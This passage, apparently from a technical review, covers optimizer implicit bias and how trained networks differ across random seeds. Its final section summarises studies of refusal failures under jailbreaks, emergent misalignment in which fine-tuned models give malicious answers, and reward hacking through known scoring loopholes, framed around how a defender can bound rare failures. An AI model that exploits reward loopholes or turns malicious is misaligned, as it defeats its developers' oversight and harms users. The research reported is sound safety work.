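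The small constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero can also affect which solution the optimizer reaches. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that Muon with this constant, and with its usual approximate formula for the ideal step, ends at the same solution as gradient descent. This happens because the gradient vanishes as the loss approaches zero. Muon divides the gradient G by ‖G‖ + ε, with ε = 10⁻⁷ by default. Once ‖G‖ is much smaller than ε, the result is nearly G/ε. The approximate formula is nearly linear for such small inputs, so each step is almost an ordinary gradient step. Adam with a similar constant also ends at the Euclidean solution.

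Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training, while Wu, Mansouri and Zhu keep it because it eventually dominates. Both results concern infinitely long training, so neither shows what a network looks like when a developer stops training it. In Wu, Mansouri and Zhu's experiments on a single-example problem, the change to gradient-descent behaviour began earlier when the constant was larger. Their proof covers only linear models trained on full batches.

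With weight decay, the weights no longer grow forever. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the known result that, if training with decay λ converges, AdamW converges to weights no larger than 1/λ and Muon to weight matrices with singular values no larger than 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, which is loose compared with typical initial weights, which are below 0.1. GPT-2 weight matrices trained with AdamW and Muon still had clearly different singular values.

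### Step size and noise as a hidden penalty

Gradient descent with a finite step size η follows, to a good approximation, the path that infinitesimal steps would take on a modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The extra term penalizes places where the loss is steep, and larger steps strengthen the penalty. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin named this effect implicit gradient regularization in a 2021 paper.

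The formula is easy to check for the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. Infinitesimal steps over the same time multiply it by e^(−ηh), which is about 1 − ηh + η²h²/2. Replacing h with h + ηh²/2 in the exponent removes the difference up to second order in η, and ½(h + ηh²/2)w² is the modified loss.

In the small network with output abx, infinitesimal steps preserve a² − b², but finite steps do not. With input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and one step with error e = ab − 1 changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea. Squaring and subtracting gives

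new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (a² − b²).

Each step therefore moves a and b slightly closer in size. This stops when the error reaches zero, but gradient noise can keep it going. If noisy targets held the error near 0.1, halving a² − b² would take about 690,000 steps at η = 0.01 and about 6,900 at η = 0.1.

Large steps also rule out some solutions. On the loss ½hw², which has curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w grows without limit if h is above 2/η. At a perfect fit of the abx network, the largest curvature is a² + b². With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (3, 1/3), where it is 9.1. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on real networks typically operates at this "edge of stability". The largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near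 it while the loss continues to fall unevenly.

All perfect fits of the abx network compute the same function, so the hidden penalty affects only the weights. In larger networks, the penalty can also change the function. But curvature alone doesn't reliably predict a network's behaviour, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the curvature without changing any output.

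### How long the initial scale matters

The penalties accumulate over training, and Das and colleagues used this to explain their ResNet-9 results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They define initialization memory as the spread in average test accuracy across different initial weight scales. In the low-learning-rate runs with batches of 128, this spread was 26.5 percentage points for plain SGD and 4 to 5 for Adam, AdamW and Muon, while the well-tuned SGD recipe had no initialization memory.

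Slow SGD produced about the same spread after 5,000 passes through the data as after 300. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points with batches of 16, but it was still 23.8 points with batches of 128. Adding a strong penalty on large weights at the higher rate reduced it to 0.3 points for both batch sizes.

Das and colleagues explain this pattern with three measures of accumulated change. With learning rate η, batch size b and weight penalty λ, they are the sums over all steps of

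- η²/b for the effect of finite, noisy steps in SGD,
- ηλ for the weight penalty,
- η for Adam and similar methods.

Because η² is tiny at small learning rates, the first sum for slow SGD with batches of 128 is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and the higher learning rate, it reaches 4.7. The weight penalty behaves similarly. With batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points at a sum of 0.94 and less than one point at a sum of 4.7. Das and colleagues prove such time scales only for simple linear networks and present them as an organizing principle for real networks. Their experiments cover only image classifiers with one kind of architecture.

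### When the preferred solution is brittle

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin theorem to explain why linear classifiers do well on new data, since standard bounds limit the error of large-margin classifiers. A large margin can also make a classifier more robust. Lyu and Li found that after longer training, both training and test images had to change more before the network changed their labels.

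These benefits assume that new inputs resemble the training data. In the example with input (5, 2, 2, 2), gradient descent's solution relies mostly on the first feature because it is the largest, and fails when that feature changes sign. Adam's solution still works after this change but fails on (5, −2, −2, −2), where gradient descent's solution is right, so neither bias is safer in general.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated the problem in neural networks. They joined images of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the picture was enough to identify the class. Randomizing the digits reduced the trained networks' accuracy to about chance, while randomizing the vehicles made almost no difference, so the networks had learned to use only the digits, the simpler feature. In synthetic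 tests, networks relied on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better. Teney and colleagues' coloured-band experiment later tied such shortcuts to the strength of the bias toward simplicity.

Shah and colleagues also found that combining several independently trained networks could fail to solve the problem. If every seed leads to the same shortcut, the networks fail on the same inputs, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. For a defender who trains extra networks for comparison, low variation between seeds makes behaviour more predictable but not necessarily better.

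### From a limit to a distribution

When every starting point leads to the same limit, a theorem about that limit also describes the whole distribution of trained weights. Gradient descent on a separable linear problem has this property because the weights from all seeds converge to the same direction, though slowly. In the example with x = (1, 0), if both initial weights are standard Gaussians, the directions at t = 1,000,000 still have a standard deviation of about 4 degrees.

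However long training lasts, these seeds disagree on the new input (0, 1). Its score is w₂, which keeps its initial value throughout training, so half of the seeds label the input positive and half negative. Convergence in direction guarantees agreement only on inputs with a nonzero score under the limiting classifier, and a rare trigger may involve features that the training data do not constrain.

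With other optimizers, the direction the weights converge to may depend on the starting point and the step size, even for linear models. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work in which this can happen with AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam.

For networks with several layers, training runs with different seeds can converge to different KKT points. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is r(w₁)²x₁ + r(w₂)²x₂, where r is ReLU, and its initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. It is trained with the loss e^(−output) and infinitesimal steps on the single example (2, 1), which has a positive label.

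If w₁ starts positive, as it does for half of the seeds, it eventually outgrows w₂, and the normalized margin approaches 2. If only w₂ starts positive, as it does for a quarter of the seeds, w₁ has zero gradient and never moves. The network still fits the example, but its normalized margin approaches 1. For the remaining quarter, the gradient is zero and the network never fits the example. On the new input (−1, 1), networks of the first kind eventually give a negative label and those of the second kind a positive one. Lyu and Li's theorem holds for every network that fits the example, but it doesn't determine that two thirds of them are of the first kind and one third of the second. Those proportions depend on the initialization distribution and the path of training.

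A defender who wants to bound the risk of a rare bad network needs such proportions, and none of these margin theorems provides them. The theorems' assumptions also fail for large language models. Text is not perfectly predictable, so ordinary pretraining does not drive the loss to zero, and biases, normalization and residual connections generally break the scaling property that Lyu and Li's proof requires.

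## How much networks differ from one random seed to the next

Researchers can estimate how often a training recipe produces each kind of network by running it with many different seeds. The runs can differ in their average score, their answers to individual inputs and the internal mechanism behind those answers, and runs that match in one respect may differ in another. Two image classifiers with 95% test accuracy may misclassify different images. Even classifiers that agree on every test image may rely on different features, which would show only on other kinds of images.

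### Lucky seeds in image classification

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 images from 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. That range is about eight standard deviations, roughly what 10,000 draws from a bell curve would give, so no seed gave a drastically different score. Training from 500 seeds for twice as long raised the average to 90.70% but barely narrowed the spread. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

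Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that the advantage of a lucky seed mostly does not carry over to new images. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data each time, and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 percentage points on the other half.

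Jordan's explanation is that a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. For each test image i, let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that get it wrong. If the errors in each run are independent coin flips with these probabilities, the test error on n images has variance

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Suppose a test set has 100 images. Every run gets 85 of them right and 5 wrong, and the other 10 are toss-ups. The average accuracy is 90%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. One run in 1,024 gets all the toss-ups right and scores 95%, but its expected score on 100 new images of the same kind is 90%, the same as any other run's. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 points.

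The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for Jordan's network, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For networks trained for four passes through the data, the same estimate was 0.52 points, so seeds affect the quality of undertrained networks. This may also be true of Picard's short runs.

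Runs with nearly equal accuracy still disagree about many individual images. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. The runs classified both correctly 21.83% of the time, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. After 128 passes through the data, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images, about as many as a single run gets wrong.

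Yiding Jiang and colleagues explained in 2021 why these two rates should be similar. The runs are well calibrated as a group, which means if 30% to 40% of them label certain images as cats, about 30% to 40% of those images are cats. For two-class tasks, Jordan proved that calibration also determines the spread of test scores. If real differences in quality between runs are negligible, the variance is the average error rate divided by 2n. This formula predicted the spread almost perfectly on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

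Such a small variance in overall accuracy does not rule out rare faults. Suppose one run in ten fails on every input of an unusual kind that makes up one input in a thousand. This fault adds 0.001² × 0.1 × 0.9 to the variance of the true error rate, a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. It could account for nearly all the real variation that Jordan detected, and a fault affecting one input in 100,000 would add too little variance to notice.

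### Language models trained from several seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) publicly released 50 language-model training runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used about 300 billion tokens. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

Within each size, runs had similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two of the ten runs with 410 million weights. In those two, training loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier, so the results from smaller models gave no reason to expect these failures. With only ten runs, the failure rate at 410 million weights is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

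In the two runs, summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, were unusual long before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final accuracy from such statistics only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

As with image classifiers, models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

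The models' internal activations were more consistent, in that simple classifiers trained on them could recover parts of speech, names and other linguistic information about equally well for every seed. This is evidence that the models contain the same information, but it doesn't show whether they use it in the same way.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the ten seeds at each size gave to every possible next token. They found four phases:

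1. Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is, and their predictions become much more alike.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context, and their predictions diverge sharply.
4. From then on, their predictions slowly become more similar again, at least in the larger models.

Each model kept getting better at predicting text while the models were diverging. This is possible because two models that both ignore context can agree almost exactly. If each then learns to use a different clue, both improve but agree less.

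Across seeds, larger models converged again faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The results for models with 410 million weights may understate how well normal runs agree, because the five seeds include one of the two failed runs. Models agreed best on common tokens and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. A defender looking for rare failures is therefore interested in the cases where seeds differ most.

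Individual benchmark scores can still vary a good deal between seeds at 1.3 billion weights. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model of this size eight times, each with a different seed, on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by 8 and 9 points on two tests that require extracting information from documents. Some of this variation is presumably the kind of luck that Jordan described, since each benchmark has a limited number of questions, but Allen-Zhu did not separate it from real differences in ability.

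Averaging over many benchmarks hides much of this variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, but a spread of 1.6 points on a grammar test.

Repeated runs are rarer for larger models. According to van der Wal and colleagues, a group led by Lovish Madaan trained ten models with 7 billion weights each in 2024 but did not release the checkpoints. *ReScraper* (2026) measured variation between seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million weights, and describes this as common practice because pretraining is expensive. Frontier developers rarely publish repeated full pretraining runs, so there is little public evidence on how much their models would change with another seed.

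### Where the variation comes from

Varying just one of the random choices in training can change test accuracy about as much as varying all of them. Jordan varied one at a time and fixed the rest. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points in test accuracy, compared with 0.160 when everything varied. Varying only the data order, or only the random alterations of the training images, had about the same effect.

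Changing one starting weight slightly can make trained networks differ almost as much as changing the seed. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training and left everything else the same. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. The gap between the two cases was clearer after shorter training.

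In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed that this sensitivity is concentrated at the very start of training. They made training fully deterministic, copied a network at a chosen step, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start led to a large loss barrier between the two trained versions, meaning that the loss was much higher between them than at either one. Small changes had far less effect after the first 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

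The internal activations of the two versions also differed more when the change came earlier, and reordering neurons did not remove the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks compute different functions, though better matching of the neurons might reduce the barriers. Wider, shallower networks were less sensitive to the change, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training, but combining these measures did not eliminate the effect.

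Hardware can introduce small changes of this kind. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms. Processors working in parallel may add the gradients in a different order each time. Jordan found that changing only the numerical precision of the first training step had an effect similar to changing one weight.

In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), language-model runs repeated with the same nominal seed differed by at most 0.0029 in validation loss. The repeated runs may still have produced different networks, because even runs with different seeds can have nearly equal loss. ARC's "train and explain" proposal relies on the seed, which may not be enough to reproduce a run unless the software is deterministic.

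Initialization and data order also have overlapping effects in language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) lowered the loss by combining the predictions of several models trained on the same data from different seeds. Varying only the initial weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of varying both. For an image generator, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that initialization alone produced 67% of the full spread in quality scores, data order alone 51%, and the random noise used in the training loss 77%. Because these effects overlap, saying that a certain percentage of the variation "comes from" initialization is misleading.

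Combining models trained from different seeds can lower the loss more than enlarging a single model. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that, with 200 million tokens of training text, combining ever more models of 300 million weights each would bring the loss to 3.34, while enlarging one model without limit would bring it to 3.43. Combining the models helps only because different seeds lead to different predictions.

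The effect of a network's initial weights can depend on the order of its training data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took ten seeds, pretrained a model on each of the 90 combinations of one seed's initial weights with another's data order, and measured how well the models generalized after fine-tuning. The score of a seed's original pairing predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Each combination was run only once, so the experiment could have missed weaker effects.

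The same paper attributes 89.9% of the variance in generalization after fine-tuning to the pretraining seed. In that setting, a developer who pretrains once and repeats only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute, would see about a tenth of the variance. Fine-tuning's share can be larger. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model, 1,000 times from the same pretrained weights. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller BERT-base.

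Pretrained networks are usually much less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining does not always reduce this sensitivity. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on two language tasks, the checkpoints with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour on other data

Before these experiments, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported in a 2020 paper that copies of BERT with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalized. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification in a 2022 paper. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce several solutions that do equally well on the usual test data but behave differently elsewhere.

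Jordan measured this effect with 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.034 percentage points on photographs similar to the training set and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, a variance 57 times as large. Among 50 such runs, we would expect some pair to differ by more than a point in accuracy on sketches.

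Networks that did well on one unfamiliar kind of image did not tend to do better on others. Accuracy on sketches was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet, another dataset that differs from the training photographs. The only sizeable correlation was between two datasets that both contain many sketch-like images, and accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. A defender who wants to know how seeds differ on a particular kind of input would apparently have to test that kind of input.

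Jordan does not know why networks vary more on unfamiliar data, but cites a theory of simple linear classifiers in which the output depends more on the initial weights when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The two-weight model behaves similarly on inputs that its training example does not constrain. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that, in neural networks, initialization and data order affected behaviour outside the training distribution about equally, while neither affected accuracy on familiar data.

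### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Sometimes the runs fall into two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between.

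Variation between seeds can make progress look more sudden than it is. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the fraction of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one network at each size could see a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seeds. There was also a real threshold, since networks with only one layer never succeeded on longer numbers.

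In another experiment, the task was to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training data fitted two rules of grammar. One moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. Given "The unicorn that can sing does move", the main-clause rule correctly produces "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while the other produces "Can the unicorn that sing does move?"

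The question examples in training never distinguished the two rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. Zhao and colleagues trained each network from 80 random seeds on data that mostly favoured the correct rule. On sentences that separated the rules, three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

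An average score would hide this difference. If 70% of the six-layer networks scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their average would be 70%, although no network would score near that. Testing a particular network on questions like those in the training data would not show which rule it had learned.

Zhao and colleagues also found two groups in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They started from the pretrained model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this with 80 seeds.

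When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups. One still scored close to zero, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs learned the format. A model three times as large learned it in every run at 10%.

The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability given to the correct answer instead of counting right answers, so they are not just a result of all-or-nothing scoring. But the distribution of overall training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. Runs can therefore have similar training loss, the quantity developers watch most closely during training, and still differ in whether they have a particular ability.

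In these experiments, the outcome depended most on the seed when the model was barely large enough, or had barely enough relevant data, to learn the ability. A frontier model is presumably well past that point for simple grammar. For abilities that have only just appeared, one training run may be a poor predictor of another run of the same recipe.

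## Whether refusal and misalignment repeat across training runs

Testing one model for safety is informative about other models trained with the same recipe if the recipe determines the behaviour, but if the behaviour depends on the random seed, every new run needs its own tests. In studies that repeat training, the recipe has a large influence on how often models misbehave, but the inputs on which they misbehave vary a good deal between runs.

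### Refusal in 150 small language models

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most studies of how random seeds affect safety repeat only the post-training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared models that differ in both stages. They started from 75 publicly released pretrained models with a billion weights each, trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They then produced 150 models by giving each one the same safety post-training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

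Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 test prompts, and an automatic classifier labelled the refusals. A model's refusal profile is the list of its refusal rates on the individual prompts. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of every pair of models and corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt:

| Pair of models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
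| Same pretraining dataset, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining datasets and runs | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The same ordering held for each of the 25 datasets. On the one dataset also tested at smaller model sizes, the drop from a new pretraining seed was slightly larger, at 0.204 for models with 150 million weights and 0.211 for those with 300 million.

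Some prompts are harder to refuse than others for nearly every model, so part of the 0.811 correlation would appear even between unrelated models. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used a subset of 1,212 prompts made from recurring parts, estimated each part's average effect, and subtracted it. The remaining variation had a correlation of 0.946 within a pretraining run but only 0.421 between seeds.

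The classifier missed many refusals, putting the average rate of non-refusal at 53% when an audit suggested 28%. To check whether these errors had created the pattern, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Their labels gave a difference of 0.156 between same-run and different-run pairs, compared with 0.203 from the classifier on the same responses. With only four models, the 95% interval for the hand-labelled difference is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

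Other parts of the training recipe can matter more than the pretraining seed. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with examples from other public sources, models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 across the two versions, and models from different runs correlated at 0.470. So the pretraining run has the largest effect on the profile only if the safety training stays the same. Among models trained with the new examples, changing the pretraining seed still lowered the correlation by 0.178.

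### How often a model refuses

The pretraining dataset matters more for a model's overall refusal rate than for its refusals of individual prompts, and a developer may care more about the overall rate. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in that rate to the pretraining dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%, and the estimate was 23% with a second classifier.

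By these estimates, a developer who pretrains once and repeats only the post-training would miss about 60% of the variance between runs of one recipe. The standard deviation of the overall rate was about 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. With B pretraining runs and P post-training seeds for each, the standard error of a recipe's average rate is

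√(2.7²/B + 2.1²/(BP)).

A single model gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. Using four post-training seeds on one pretrained model reduces it only to 2.9, while using two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduces it to 2.4, and using three reduces it to 2.0. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so comparing two datasets with one model each puts them in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23% of the time.

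### Rerunning the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same code, data and initial weights. Small rounding differences in the hardware made the weights of such runs diverge starting at the first training step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

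The refusal profiles diverged too. After post-training, the profiles of models from the three runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same dataset, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models from one pretraining run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect. With ordinary software, the seed has little influence on which prompts a model refuses.

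Yet a model's profile can identify the pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same pretraining run every time when they used the full set of prompts, and 98% of the time when they used 50 randomly chosen prompts. When the safety data had changed, all 12 models they tested still matched their own runs on the full set, but matches based on 50 prompts were correct only 14% of the time.

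All this evidence comes from models that have at most a billion weights and were post-trained without reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on each of two general instruction datasets from which others had removed safety-related questions. They used five seeds per combination and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, so the direction of the effect seems to come from the training recipe rather than the seed.

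The size of the effect depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that difference comes from randomness in the models' responses, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. A researcher who trained one model with each of two recipes could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the recipe.

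*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes on a model with 8 billion weights. The rate of unsafe responses differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, but the rate at which models refused harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. Two seeds per recipe give only a rough indication of the full spread.

Two models can also have similar refusal scores and then respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) copied one partly pretrained model and trained each copy on a different final 500 million tokens of text. After identical instruction training, the copies' refusal scores were within about one point of each other. The researchers then trained all the copies on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the copy whose final text came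 from the general web and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety-related text. Across three post-training seeds, the standard deviations of these drops were only 0.8 and 0.1 points, respectively.

The small spread is good evidence that the final pretraining text caused the difference. But the copies share most of one pretraining run, so the comparison can't measure how much the losses would vary if pretraining were repeated. The result also means that a developer who finds two runs equally safe midway through training can't assume they will end up equally safe.

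### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds per dataset. Every dataset caused significant misalignment, to a similar degree. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

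Open models were much less consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 of them, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and a language model scored both copies' responses for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the insecure copy scored significantly lower than the secure one. Of the 11 models tested with two seeds, two showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, three with one and six with neither. The twelfth model, tested with one seed, did not show it.

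These counts probably exaggerate the effect of the seed, because each depends on a yes-or-no test of significance. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the difference in scores was 2.06 points with one seed and 0.99 with the other. The smaller difference had a p-value of 0.051, so the model narrowly missed counting as consistent. In another model, the secure copy scored significantly lower than the insecure one with one of the seeds. With 23 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one such result by chance.

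The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning after a model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistent models, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

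Results from small models may not predict those from large ones. The two models that showed the effect with both seeds have 671 billion and 235 billion weights, and no model with 120 billion or fewer did so. The training data also mattered, since training on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models. That result is less surprising than the one for code, because the test included questions about safety and harm.

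Seemingly minor details of the data can change the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when the training examples kept their content but changed format, for instance from requests for advice to coding tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise describes the effect as highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning-rate schedules did not lead to meaningfully different solutions. A developer therefore has to keep the training recipe fixed, down to the format of the examples, to use one run as evidence about another.

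### When reward hacking takes over

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied it in 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole.

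Onset varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues split ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. Five runs are therefore too few to predict even the typical onset reliably, and the earliest onset in a large number of runs is harder still to predict.

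Deng and colleagues got better predictions from a simulator that tracks how the probabilities of correct and hacked answers change on each problem. Fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, it predicted the median onset for a model with 4 billion weights to within 11.3% on average. They also used it to choose new orderings of the training problems, and in real runs these delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. The training recipe can therefore matter more than ordinary variation between seeds. The simulator assumes that the target run draws on the same pool of problems, and it can track only types of behaviour that researchers already know how to label.

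*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers took models that already misbehaved and trained them to give more consistent answers. In one setting, this training lowered the rate of reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the rate rose in about 20% of runs. The 25 or so runs combined five models with five seeds each, so some of the increases may be due to the choice of model rather than the seed.

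### What a few clean runs can rule out

A handful of training runs can miss rare outcomes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 small agents to reach a white line in a maze, changing only the seed, then let each agent choose between two unfamiliar objects. One capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the rate of this preference is one in 512, ten training runs would have about a 2% chance of including an example. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched many measurements for outliers, so it isn't surprising that they found some, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which unusual preference to look for either.

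The calculation for test inputs also works for training runs. If a recipe produces a bad network with probability q, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The table gives the bound for several numbers of clean runs, and the probability of seeing at least one bad network if the true rate is 1%.

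| Independent runs | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of catching a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 6% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

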